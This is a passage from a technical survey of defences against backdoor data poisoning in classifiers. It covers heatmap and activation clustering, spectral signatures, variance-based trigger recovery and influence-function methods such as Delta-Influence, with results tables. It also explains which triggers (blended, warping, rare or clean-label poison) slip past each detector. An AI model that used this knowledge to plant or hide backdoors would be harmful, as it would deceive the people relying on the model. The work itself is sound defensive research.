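Here $m$ sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. For a sticker, $m$ is 1 inside a small area and 0 everywhere else. For a blended trigger, $m$ might be 0.1 everywhere, which lays a faint pattern over the whole picture.

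Februus would have to remove the entire image to remove a blended trigger. If it removed a quarter, three quarters of the pattern would remain, which might well be enough to activate the backdoor. The region that SentiNet cuts out contains only a fraction of the pattern. That fraction may be too weak to change the labels of other images, in which case the attack would look like a harmless detail. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that triggers spread over the image may challenge their method, and Doan and colleagues exclude triggers made of perturbation noise from the attacks they set out to stop.

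NeuronInspect does not need to cut anything out, and it did detect one image-wide trigger. When Huang and colleagues laid a translucent pattern over whole traffic signs, NeuronInspect's anomaly index was 2.24, while Neural Cleanse's was 1.44 and missed the trigger. A fixed pattern affects the same pixels in every image, so the heatmaps may still have been persistent even though they covered a larger area. But 2.24 was only just above the detection threshold, and every sticker trigger scored at least 3.04.

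The warping attack that Guo and colleagues describe lacks even a fixed pattern. It moves pixels slightly instead of adding anything, so the changes depend on the picture. For example, a warp changes a lot along the edge of a sign but almost nothing on a plain wall. A piece of a warped image pasted onto another image would carry distorted bits of the first picture, but the rest of the second would not be warped. The heatmaps for the target class would also be less likely to be similar across images, though Huang and colleagues did not test this.

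In text, X-GRAAD assumes that the attacker uses short, rare words, but Das and colleagues also cite backdoors that respond to a sentence structure or writing style. Every word in such a sentence may be ordinary, and misspelling one would leave the structure intact. For these triggers, a defender can compare the whole input with trusted examples instead of searching for the part that contains the trigger. A later section covers this approach.

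## Cleaning training data by grouping explanations

A company that trains its own model can search for a backdoor in the training data, which usually contains many copies of the trigger. In each class the attacker targets, poisoned and ordinary examples share a label, but the model learns to assign it based on different features. If the company computes an attribution map for every example in the class, the maps should form two groups. In the spam filter from the first section, the notes from known senders would form one group, and the spam with the nonsense word would form the other. The company can then delete the poisoned group and retrain the model.

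### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The technique began as a search for spurious correlations. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. The researchers studied a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses accurately, but its heatmaps showed that it often relied on a source tag in the corner of the picture, which about a fifth of the horse pictures had. When the researchers pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's label changed from "car" to "horse", much as a backdoor trigger would have changed it.

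Inspecting thousands of heatmaps by hand is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to group them. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class using layer-wise relevance propagation, shrinks the maps to a common size, and measures how similar they are to each other. Let $A$ be the table of similarities and $D$ the diagonal matrix of its row sums. The method calculates the eigenvalues of

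$$L = I - D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}.$$

If the maps formed completely separate groups, the number of zero eigenvalues would equal the number of groups. Real groups overlap slightly, so the analyst looks for the first large jump in the eigenvalues instead. For example, the eigenvalues 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.48 would suggest four groups. A person then inspects a few images from each group.

SpRAy found four groups among the horse pictures. The classifier relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on the source tag in the last two, one of portrait pictures and one of landscape pictures. SpRAy also found that a separate neural network used the padding around the edges of pictures as evidence for "aeroplane", which the researchers had missed when they inspected the heatmaps by hand.

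Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended SpRAy to ImageNet in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* by scoring each class on how cleanly its maps separate. To test the method on known shortcuts, they trained ten networks on MNIST, each with 20% of one digit's images in a distinctive colour. The maps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. The networks for "2" and "4" had barely learned the colour, but the network for "8" had learned it and its maps still did not separate. A high score can also be a false alarm. In ImageNet's "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct groups contained ordinary photographs.

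### From shortcuts to poison

Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, adapted this idea to poisoned data. They used a small convolutional network and the German traffic sign dataset, which has more than 52,000 images in 43 classes. In the standard attack, they put a yellow-green sticker of 3 × 3 pixels on 50 km/h signs and relabelled them as 80 km/h signs. In the clean-label attack, they used projected gradient descent to make real 80 km/h signs harder to recognise, then added the sticker. This encouraged the network to learn the sticker instead of the signs themselves.

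Their method trains the network on the suspect data and computes a heatmap for each image in the suspect class. It keeps only the pixels that account for the top 99% of the relevance, then compares the maps using the Gromov–Wasserstein distance. Let $C_{ij}$ be the distance between pixels $i$ and $j$ in one map and $C'_{kl}$ the distance between pixels $k$ and $l$ in the other. If $T_{ik}$ is the amount of relevance at pixel $i$ that is matched to pixel $k$, the method looks for the matching that gives

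$$\min_T \sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(C_{ij}-C'_{kl}\big)^2\,T_{ik}T_{jl}.$$

The formula compares distances within each map, so the position of the pattern does not matter. Suppose two maps each have their relevance split equally between two neighbouring pixels, with the pair in one corner of the first map and in the opposite corner of the second. The result is 0, because the patterns have the same shape. If the two pixels in one map are instead 20 pixels apart, the result is 180.5. A sticker should therefore produce maps that are similar by this measure wherever the attacker puts it.

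Finally, k-means divides the maps into two clusters. It assigns each map to the nearer of two centres, recalculates the centres, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

### Deciding which cluster to delete

K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean. Schulth and colleagues assume the defender already knows which class to suspect, but in practice a defender needs a way to tell whether either cluster is poisoned. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) proposed three tests for a similar method, activation clustering. It groups the last hidden layer's activations instead of heatmaps, after reducing the activations to about ten numbers per example.

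The simplest way to detect a poisoned class is to compare the sizes of its two clusters. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 15% of a class, the clusters usually contained 15% and 85% of the examples, while most clean classes split more evenly. But two clean classes split 30/70, so cluster size might not reveal an attack that poisoned a third of the class.

The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but a class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

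The most reliable test was to retrain the model without one cluster and then use it to classify the excluded examples. The test divides the number of examples the model assigns to their given label by the number it assigns to the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.54 for clean ones. The test works because relabelled poison still looks like its original class, so it may be less reliable for clean-label poison, whose labels are correct.

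Chen and colleagues also repaired the model by giving the poisoned digits their original labels and continuing training, instead of deleting them and retraining from scratch. This took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset for a new model. The error rate in every class, measured on both clean and poisoned data, fell from over 31% to at most 1.6%. Anders and colleagues also correct models without deleting data, which a later section covers.

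### Heatmaps compared with activations

Schulth and colleagues tested both kinds of clustering on the traffic signs. The table gives the share of poisoned images each method caught and the share of clean images it wrongly flagged in the suspect class.

| Attack | Share of class poisoned | Activations, caught | Activations, clean flagged | Heatmaps, caught | Heatmaps, clean flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
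| Standard | 33% | 90.8% | 3.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| | 15% | 99.3% | 27.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| | 10% | 96.2% | 13.8% | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| | 5% | 20.7% | 40.1% | 90.8% | 0.1% |
| | 2% | 0.0% | 46.0% | 0.0% | 46.1% |
| Clean-label | 33% | 97.2% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| | 15% | 89.2% | 0.0% | 96.7% | 0.0% |
| | 10% | 89.7% | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.0% |
| | 5% | 84.2% | 0.1% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| | 2% | 100.0% | 44.6% | 100.0% | 45.6% |

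At poisoning rates of 5% and above, heatmap clustering flags almost no clean images and usually catches more of the poison than activation clustering. Its advantage could come from either the heatmaps or the distance measure, because activation clustering used a different measure, straight-line distance. Schulth and colleagues also reduced the activations with principal component analysis, although Chen and colleagues had found that independent component analysis worked better. In Chen and colleagues' tests, activation clustering separated the poison perfectly on American road signs and film reviews. It was 99.97% accurate on MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

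Schulth and colleagues conclude that heatmap clustering performs consistently better than activation clustering, but their results for faint triggers are less clear. When they made the clean-label sticker about a quarter as strong, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time. Activation clustering caught 90% of the poisoned images and heatmap clustering caught 74%, but activation clustering also flagged 7% of the clean images, while heatmap clustering flagged 1%. Heatmap clustering is much slower, so they suggest using activations for an initial check and heatmaps to investigate suspicious classes.

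They report no retraining results, so it is unclear whether removing most of the poison would disable the backdoor. In the standard attack with 5% poison, heatmap clustering would leave poison equal to nearly 0.5% of the original class. The attack succeeded every time at 2%, the lowest rate tested. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports perfect attack success at only 1% poison for models that process computer code.

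### Why correct labels can hide poison

Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), also use activations but rank the examples instead of clustering them. Within each class, the method finds the direction $v$ in which the activations vary most. An example with activations $a_i$ receives the score

$$\tau_i = \big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

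where $\bar a$ is the class average. Suppose poison makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the class and its centre lies a distance $\Delta$ from the clean centre along $v$. A typical poisoned example then scores $(1-\varepsilon)^2\Delta^2$ and a typical clean one $\varepsilon^2\Delta^2$. With 10% poison these are $0.81\Delta^2$ and $0.01\Delta^2$, but if half the class is poisoned they are equal.

According to Guo and colleagues, the method removes the highest-scoring examples from every class without first testing whether the class is poisoned. It removes one and a half times as many examples as the defender expects to be poisoned. If the defender expects up to 10%, each clean class loses 15% of its examples.

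Anders and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test how much the labels matter. When they put a small grey patch on images and relabelled them as aeroplanes, spectral signatures detected the poisoned images with an AUROC of 1.00. When they put the same patch on 25% of the real aeroplanes, the AUROC was about 0.50. In the relabelled images, the patch was the only evidence for the new label and had to outweigh the evidence for their true class. The real aeroplanes had enough other evidence for their label, so the network could classify them with little reliance on the patch. Spectral signatures detect images that are unusual for their class, and an aeroplane with a small patch is still much like other aeroplanes.

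However, the perfect score is puzzling. Anders and colleagues describe relabelling 10% of all the training images, which would mean that about half the images labelled as aeroplanes were poisoned. With that proportion, the formula predicts almost no separation unless the poisoned activations also vary more along $v$.

Schulth and colleagues found clean-label poison no harder to detect. With 5% poison, activation clustering caught 84% of the clean-label images but only 21% of the relabelled ones. Their result may differ from Anders and colleagues' because they made the signs harder to recognise so that the network would rely on the sticker, and this distortion may also have changed the activations. If so, an attack that does not distort the images is harder to detect but weaker.

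The clean-label figures for activation clustering also come from a favourable run. Schulth and colleagues repeated the test ten times with 15% poison, varying the images and the position of the sticker. On average, activation clustering wrongly flagged 17% of clean images, compared with none in the favourable run. Heatmap clustering wrongly flagged an average of 0.02%.

Some clean-label attacks without a trigger make a poisoned example's activations similar to those of another class. Guo and colleagues describe a defence by Peri and colleagues that removes an example if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. On CIFAR-10, it removed all the poisoned examples and kept more than 95% of the clean ones.

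### Recovering the trigger from low-variance pixels

*Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani, 2025) presents a method that shows the analyst what the trigger looks like. The method relies on a fixed sticker putting the same colours in the same place on every poisoned image, while the rest of the picture varies.

The method first trains very small networks, which can learn a simple trigger but classify ordinary images poorly. In each class, it treats the 20 correctly classified images with the highest confidence as likely poison. It then compares how important the most influential pixel is in these images with how important it is in the ones with the lowest confidence. If the two distributions of importance differ significantly, the method treats the class as suspect.

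For each suspect class, the method averages the gradients of the 20 images and keeps the most influential pixels, giving a mask $G$. With $V$ as the variance of each pixel across the images, scaled from 0 to 1, the trigger mask is

$$m = \text{threshold}\big(G\odot(1-V)\big).$$

The method builds a mask from pixels that are influential and nearly constant. Applying the mask to the average of the 20 images gives an approximate picture of the trigger. The method pastes this pattern onto images from other classes to check that it changes their labels. It then trains a detector on gradient maps with and without the pattern, flags the poisoned examples, and trains a new model.

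Aseervatham and colleagues ran 80 experiments on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. They poisoned 10% of the data. An all-to-one attack gives every poisoned image the same label, while an all-to-all attack gives each one the label of the class after its own. They compared the method with SCAn, which groups activations; ABL, which looks for examples with unusually low training error; and AGPD, which, like SCAn, needs some clean images. The table gives the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

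| Attack | Dataset | Variance-based | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one, opaque | CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 99.6% (SCAn) |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 99.0% | 97.4% (SCAn) |
| All-to-one, blended | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 96.1% (SCAn) |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 91.6% | 85.7% (ABL) |
| All-to-all, opaque | CIFAR-10 | 93.6% | 84.9% (AGPD) |
| | Tiny ImageNet | 66.5% | 43.5% (ABL) |
| All-to-all, blended | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 76.8% (AGPD) |
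| | Tiny ImageNet | 17.2% | 28.3% (AGPD) |

The all-to-one results on Tiny ImageNet are less impressive than they look. The attack poisons 10% of the whole dataset and gives all those images the same label, so the target class contains about 10,000 poisoned images and only 450 clean ones. Flagging every image in that class would give an F1 score of about 98%.

In the all-to-all attack, each Tiny ImageNet class has only about 50 poisoned images. The method searches for triggers in the fifth of the data that it holds back from training, which would contain about ten of those images. It selects 20 images as likely poisoned, so at least half of them must be clean, and these clean images obscure the trigger.

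Blending makes the trigger even harder to find. If the trigger has strength $\alpha$, each pixel it covers keeps $(1-\alpha)^2$ of its original variance. This is 0 for an opaque sticker, 25% at half strength and 81% at 10% strength. In the all-to-all attacks, the F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% at half strength to 56% at 10%. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 43% to 0%.

### Varied classes, moving triggers and rare poison

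All these methods are less reliable when a class contains natural groups. The traffic-sign tests avoided much of this difficulty because every 80 km/h sign has the same design. In one harder test of activation clustering, Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with images of 4, 5 and 6. The method still separated the poison with 99.9% accuracy. They suggest that natural variety within a class has little effect on the last layer because the network does not have to distinguish examples that share a label. Heatmaps may be more sensitive to this variety, since they depend on where the evidence lies in each picture. SpRAy, for example, put riders and hurdles in separate groups.

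Guo and colleagues describe cases in which the activations do not separate well either, such as a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. Xiang and colleagues detected that trigger by letting the algorithm choose the number of clusters and then blurring the images in each cluster. Blurring disrupted the trigger, so the classifier assigned the poisoned images to their true class again. Backdoors that work only on images from one class are also harder to separate.

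A trigger that changes position can split the poison into several groups. This may be why SpRAy put the source tags on portrait and landscape pictures in different groups. The Gromov–Wasserstein distance should prevent this splitting for a compact sticker, but not for a warp whose shape changes with the picture. The variance-based defence requires the trigger to stay in a fixed position, and Aseervatham and colleagues leave moving triggers to future work. However, the defence can handle a large trigger. When the trigger was a picture of a cat covering the whole image, the defence had F1 scores of at least 99.9% in the opaque all-to-one attacks.

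Rare poison is hard to separate even in a uniform class. When Schulth and colleagues poisoned only 2% of the traffic-sign class, k-means split the clean signs roughly in half and put all the poison on one side. In the clean-label attack, the method happened to flag that side, so it caught all the poison. This 100% catch rate is misleading because only about 4% of the flagged images were poisoned, and deleting every flagged image would have removed nearly half of the clean signs. If the defender has already seen the model make a wrong prediction, they can instead rank the training examples by their influence on that prediction, which doesn't require the poison to form a group.

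## Tracing a wrong prediction to poisoned training examples

Influence functions can rank the training examples behind a wrong prediction without retraining the model. Hampel introduced them in statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017.

### How the influence function works

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on training example $i$, which is the measure of error that training tries to reduce, for a model with parameters $\theta$. Give each example a weight $w_i$, normally 1. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the weighted sum of the losses, and at that minimum the gradients cancel out:

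$$\sum_j w_j \nabla \ell_j(\hat\theta) = 0 .$$

If the weight of example $i$ changes slightly, $\hat\theta$ has to move to keep this sum at zero. Differentiating the equation shows how far it moves:

$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{dw_i} = -H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Removing the example lowers its weight from 1 to 0, so the estimated change in the parameters is $H^{-1}\nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta)$. Multiplying by the gradient of the loss $L$ on a test case $z$ turns this into an estimated change in that loss:

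$$I(i,z) = \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\hat\theta).$$

The training gradient measures how much the training example's loss changes with the parameters, and the test gradient measures the same for the test case. The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss over all the training data curves around the trained parameters. To trace a wrong prediction, the defender calculates the test loss using the wrong label the model gave. A large positive score then means that removing the training example should make the model less likely to give that label.

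### A case by hand

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$ that estimates the mean of ten training points, nine at 0 and one at 10. With the loss $\ell_i = (x_i-\theta)^2/2$, the best estimate is the mean, 1. Each loss has a second derivative of 1, so their sum is $H=10$. The gradient at the outlier is $1-10=-9$, and the influence function predicts that removing it will change the mean by $-9/10$, from 1 to 0.1, but the mean of the remaining nine points is 0.

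The influence function underestimates the change because it extrapolates in a straight line from the effect of a tiny change in weight. If the outlier has weight $w$, the mean is $10w/(9+w)$. The slope of this curve is 0.9 at $w=1$ but rises to 1.11 as $w$ approaches 0, because the outlier makes up less of the total weight.

The ranking is still correct. For a test case with the value 10, the test gradient is also −9, so the outlier's score is $(-9)(-9)/10 = 8.1$. Each point at 0 has a training gradient of 1 and a score of −0.9. Retraining without the outlier would raise the test loss by 9.5, and retraining without one of the zeros would lower it by about 1.

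### Rescaled influence

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the error by removing the example from the Hessian as well. In the example above, nine points remain, so the predicted change is $-9/9=-1$, which is exactly right. For logistic regression and similar models, this correction amounts to multiplying the parameter change by a factor:

$$\text{rescaled influence} = \frac{\text{influence}}{1-h_i}.$$

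The leverage $h_i$ is the share of the curvature that example $i$ contributes in the direction where that example matters. It is 1/10 for the outlier, so the factor is 10/9. Calculating the factor doesn't require a second matrix inversion, so it adds little computation.

The correction matters most when a model has many parameters relative to its training examples. The leverages add up to at most the number of parameters, so with a million examples and a hundred parameters they average at most 0.0001. In one test with 2,048 features and 9,600 images, the average could be as high as 0.21, and the leverage of individual images could be much higher. Across image, text and audio tasks, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, retrained logistic regression models and compared the results with both estimates. The standard estimate was usually too small, while the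 rescaled one was nearly always close to the actual result.

The standard estimate can rank examples in the wrong order because its proportional error varies with their leverage. Suppose a poisoned example has an estimated influence of 0.9 and a leverage of 0.6, while a clean one has an influence of 1.2 and a leverage of 0.1. The standard estimate ranks the clean example first. After rescaling, the poisoned example has an influence of 2.25 and the clean one 1.33, so the poisoned example ranks first. In Rubinstein and Hopkins's test with cats and dogs, the standard estimate put the removed groups in the wrong order.

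Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested a simple poisoning attack on a classifier of trucks and cars, in which the attacker adds a mislabelled test image to the training data. The standard influence function tended to underestimate how much this example changed the model's score for the test image, and the rescaled version was much more accurate. They conclude that such poison could escape a detector based on standard influence but not one based on the rescaled version, though they do not expect rescaled influence to be a secure general defence. The experiment did not measure how many poisoned examples either detector would catch at a given false positive rate.

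Repeated poison is harder to handle. If the ten points are eight zeros and two tens, the mean is 2, and removing both tens would make it 0. Adding the standard estimates for the two tens gives a predicted mean of 0.4, and adding the rescaled estimates gives 0.22, because each rescaled estimate is calculated with the other ten still in the data. Rubinstein and Hopkins's accuracy guarantee likewise requires that different examples affect the model in mostly unrelated ways, but a backdoor consists of many examples from which the model learns the same rule.

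### Ranking the training set for label errors

A defender can use influence without having seen the model fail. The usual approach is to calculate each example's self-influence, which is its influence on the model's loss for that same example. In the set with one outlier, the outlier's self-influence is $81/10=8.1$, while each zero's is 0.1. A mislabelled photograph also tends to have high self-influence, because nothing else in the data supports its label, so the model would predict a different one if it had not trained on that photograph.

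The defender then checks examples from the top of the ranking and corrects or removes those with wrong labels. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) measure how quickly this finds the errors. They give some training examples random wrong labels, rank the whole set, and plot the share of the errors found against the share of the data checked. Their score is the area under this detection curve, rescaled so that the worst possible ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1.

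Suppose two of ten examples are mislabelled, and the method ranks them first and fourth. The curve is at 50% after the first check and reaches 100% after the fourth. Its average height over the ten checks is 0.85, compared with 0.95 for the best possible ranking and 0.15 for the worst, so the score is $(0.85-0.15)/(0.95-0.15)=0.875$. This equals the AUROC, because there are 16 ways to pair a mislabelled example with a correctly labelled one, and the mislabelled example ranks higher in 14 of them.

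The cost of ranking a whole dataset this way depends heavily on the method. For a 50-layer ResNet trained on a collection of animal photographs, Yolcu and colleagues estimate that calculating every self-influence with LiSSA, an early approximation to the influence function, would take about a year. Their own method replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose decision boundary depends on only some of the training examples. If $f_i$ and $f$ are the activations of the training example and the test case just before the last layer, the score for class $c$ is

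$$\lambda_{ic}\, f_i^{\top} f .$$

Fitting the support vector machine gives the number $\lambda_{ic}$, which is zero for many examples. Among the others, it is positive for those of class $c$ and negative for the rest. A later version of the work calls this method DualDA and includes it in a framework called DualXDA. On the animal photographs, DualDA attributed 2,000 test predictions 520 times faster, including preparation time, than the most efficient influence function tested. It was very good at finding wrong labels, but most of the other methods also did reasonably well, so its main advantage was speed.

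The methods differed far more in a test that resembles a clean-label backdoor. In the 2024 version of this test, Yolcu and colleagues put a fixed mark on some training images of one class without changing their labels. They then put the mark on test images from other classes and kept those that the model assigned to the marked class. A method passes on an image if the training example it ranks first also has the mark. In the later version of this shortcut test, on the animal photographs, DualDA scored perfectly, a related method scored 0.2, and all the others failed almost completely. DualXDA can also draw heatmaps on a training image and a test image to show which features connect them. For a backdoor, both heatmaps should highlight the trigger.

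Self-influence is less suited to finding backdoors than to finding random label errors, because many poisoned examples teach the model the same pattern. A model trained without one of 500 triggered images can still learn the trigger from the other 499. Similarly, if two of the ten points are tens instead of one, the self-influence of each ten falls from 8.1 to 6.4. If five are tens, it falls to 2.5, the same as for the zeros.

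### How many examples must go?

When a prediction is known to be wrong, a defender can look for a minimal forcing subset, which is the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change the prediction. The idea dates from 2020, and it gives the defender a number of examples to remove, which a ranking does not. If a spam filter passes a malicious message by a margin of 2, and the training examples that contributed most to this margin have influences of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, removing the first three should change the prediction because their influences add up to 2.2. The defender then retrains without them and checks the message again.

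Finding the smallest set exactly is impractical, since there are more than a billion ways to choose just two examples out of 50,000. Adding up individual influences is much faster but ignores how the examples interact. Ten copies of one poisoned message may each have little influence, because the model can learn the same rule from the other nine if one is removed. Removing all ten could still change the prediction.

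Retraining without a proposed subset is therefore the real test of whether a prediction depends on it. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) ran this kind of test on ordinary, correct predictions in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*. For each prediction, they removed the training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained from scratch, and increased the number removed until the prediction became wrong. Some predictions failed this way even though nobody had poisoned the data. A small subset whose removal changes a prediction is thus not evidence of an attack, since a prediction about an unusual photograph may depend on a few clean examples. The analyst can still use the subset to decide which examples to inspect.

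Removing a set of training examples may correct one prediction but leave a backdoor working on other inputs. To disable the backdoor, the defender needs to find and remove enough poisoned examples that the retrained model doesn't learn the trigger.

### Δ-Influence

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, try to find the poisoned training examples from a single affected test case. They found that ordinary influence scores flag far too many clean examples, so they measure how each score changes when they alter the test case. They give the affected image a random label and apply a common transformation, such as blurring, rotation or a change of colour, to break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label. The influence of poisoned training examples should then collapse, while the influence of most clean examples should change less or in no consistent direction.

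For training example $i$ and transformation $g_j$, the change is

$$\Delta_{ij} = I\big(i, g_j(z)\big) - I(i,z).$$

One transformation is not reliable enough, so the method applies several and counts the large drops. The table shows two invented training examples, both with high influence on the original test image.

| | Original influence | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
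| Poisoned example | 40 | −38 | −45 | −37 | −39 |
| Clean example | 30 | −2 | −25 | +3 | −4 |

A detector that flagged every influence above 25 would flag both examples. If the method counts only drops of more than 10 and allows one exception in four, it flags just the poisoned example. Li and colleagues print the influence formula with the opposite sign, but their description of falling scores fits the version used here.

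The tests of Δ-Influence used an 18-layer ResNet and three attacks. BadNets puts a small patch on images and relabels them. The frequency trigger also changes the labels but spreads a faint pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack that slightly alters training images so that the model misclassifies a chosen test image. The attacks poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% to 0.7% of CIFAR-100. The table compares Δ-Influence with EK-FAC, the influence function it builds on. EK-FAC approximates the Hessian to make the calculation feasible for deep networks.

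| Dataset and attack | EK-FAC, precision | EK-FAC, poison caught | Δ-Influence, precision | Δ-Influence, poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 2.8% | 67.1% | 17.6% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, frequency trigger | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, Witches' Brew | 0.8% | 17.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, BadNets | 3.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-100, frequency trigger | 0.9% | 96.8% | 2.9% | 100% |
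| CIFAR-100, Witches' Brew | 0.4% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 62.4% |

Retraining without the flagged examples brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. EK-FAC and activation clustering each achieved this in three. The result for the frequency trigger is particularly useful because the trigger covers the whole image, leaving no region for the heatmap methods to cut out. Removing this trigger required finding nearly all the poisoned images, whereas the BadNets patch stopped working even when some remained.

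Precision is low in every case. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found all 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 3,300 clean ones. EK-FAC flagged nearly 17,000 clean images, a third of the training set. On Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, a detector that looks for unusual frequencies in the images had higher precision than Δ-Influence, contrary to Li and colleagues' claim that their method always has the highest. It reached a precision of 10.2% and caught 93.6% of the poison. Li and colleagues also tuned each detector's settings on validation data, but a defender facing an unknown attack would have no known poison to tune on.

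The Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10 failed after the model was retrained without the images Δ-Influence had flagged, even though these included only a fifth of the poison. Li and colleagues suggest that only a few of the poisoned images make the attack work. When they removed the other four fifths instead, the attack still succeeded every time. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, some of which may have helped push the target into the wrong class, while the other set contained none. Removing only the 97 or so poisoned images in the flagged set would have settled it.

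The label change and the image change serve different purposes. With BadNets on CIFAR-100, changing only the label caught 99.1% of the poison, but precision fell from 37.3% to 3.1%. Changing only the image caught 50.6%. The starting point also matters. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, when Li and colleagues started from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image, they found 8.4% of the poison, and the attack still worked after retraining.

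Using more observed failures reduces false alarms. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, precision for the BadNets attack rose from 49.0% with one affected image to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten. The method found every poisoned example in all three cases.

Full retraining takes a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues also tried four methods of unlearning, which adjust the existing model to remove the effect of the flagged examples. The best one continues training on the remaining data, and it worked about as well as full retraining. Two others removed the attacks but made the model much less accurate, because they suppress whatever the model learned from the flagged examples, most of which were clean. The fourth failed to remove the attacks. When most flagged examples are clean, a defender should choose a method that does little harm to accuracy when it removes their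 effect.

### Retrieving the poison behind a trigger

Researchers can use planted backdoors to test training-data attribution, just as they use them to test heatmaps. Tailor and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images from each of the ten classes. They added a 3 × 3 pattern of black and white pixels to each poisoned image, using a different pattern for each class, and gave the image the label of the next class. Given a test image with one of these patterns, an attribution method had to retrieve the 50 training images with the same pattern.

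Their main score, InfoLoss, measures how much less certain the model would be about a prediction without a given set of training examples. An ordinary network gives only a single output, so they approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the variance of each prediction. If the variance is $v$ with all the data and $v_{\setminus S}$ without the set $S$, the score is

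$$\text{InfoLoss}(S) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{v_{\setminus S}}{v}.$$

For example, if removing a set raises the variance from 0.04 to 0.09, the set's score is about 0.41. The method builds the set one example at a time, always adding the example that raises the score most.

The table gives averages over 100 test images. Recall at 50 is the share of the 50 poisoned images that appear in a method's top 50. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first poisoned image, so a method that always ranks a poisoned image first scores 1.

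| Method | Recall at 50 | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| InfoLoss | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Similarity of last-layer activations | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| EK-FAC influence | 0.058 | 0.504 |
| Random choice | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.010 | 0.217 |
| TRAK | 0.009 | 0.189 |

InfoLoss retrieves all the poison, but comparing activations works almost as well and is far simpler. This makes sense for a backdoor, since training images with the same trigger and label are likely to have activations similar to those of the triggered test image. For a single training example, InfoLoss is also close to a measure of similarity. The test was probably easier than a search through the full dataset. Random choice from 50,000 images should find only 0.1% of the poison, but the table reports 1.1%, which suggests that the methods searched about 5,000 images from a single class. Witches' Brew would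 be a harder test of similarity, because its poisoned training images need not look like the image that the model gets wrong.

The poor results for EK-FAC and TRAK, another approximation to influence, probably come from the training example's gradient in the influence formula. For a standard classifier, this gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the example's label. If the model gives a poisoned image's label a probability of 0.999 and a difficult clean image's label 0.6, the errors that scale their gradients are 0.001 and 0.4. The clean image's error is 400 times larger, so the poisoned image can rank below it even when the poisoned image matches the test case more closely.

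EK-FAC may still be useful to an analyst. Its mean reciprocal rank of 0.504 is close to the 0.5 a method would score if it always ranked the first poisoned image second. An analyst who inspects the top few images will often find one with the trigger and can then search the rest of the data for the same pattern.

### When attribution scores mislead

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible. Deep networks often satisfy neither condition, since engineers usually stop training early and changing many combinations of parameters hardly affects the loss. Li and colleagues cite several studies that found influence estimates unreliable in such networks. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the rescaled version only on logistic regression models trained to convergence, so their results don't show whether it solves this problem.

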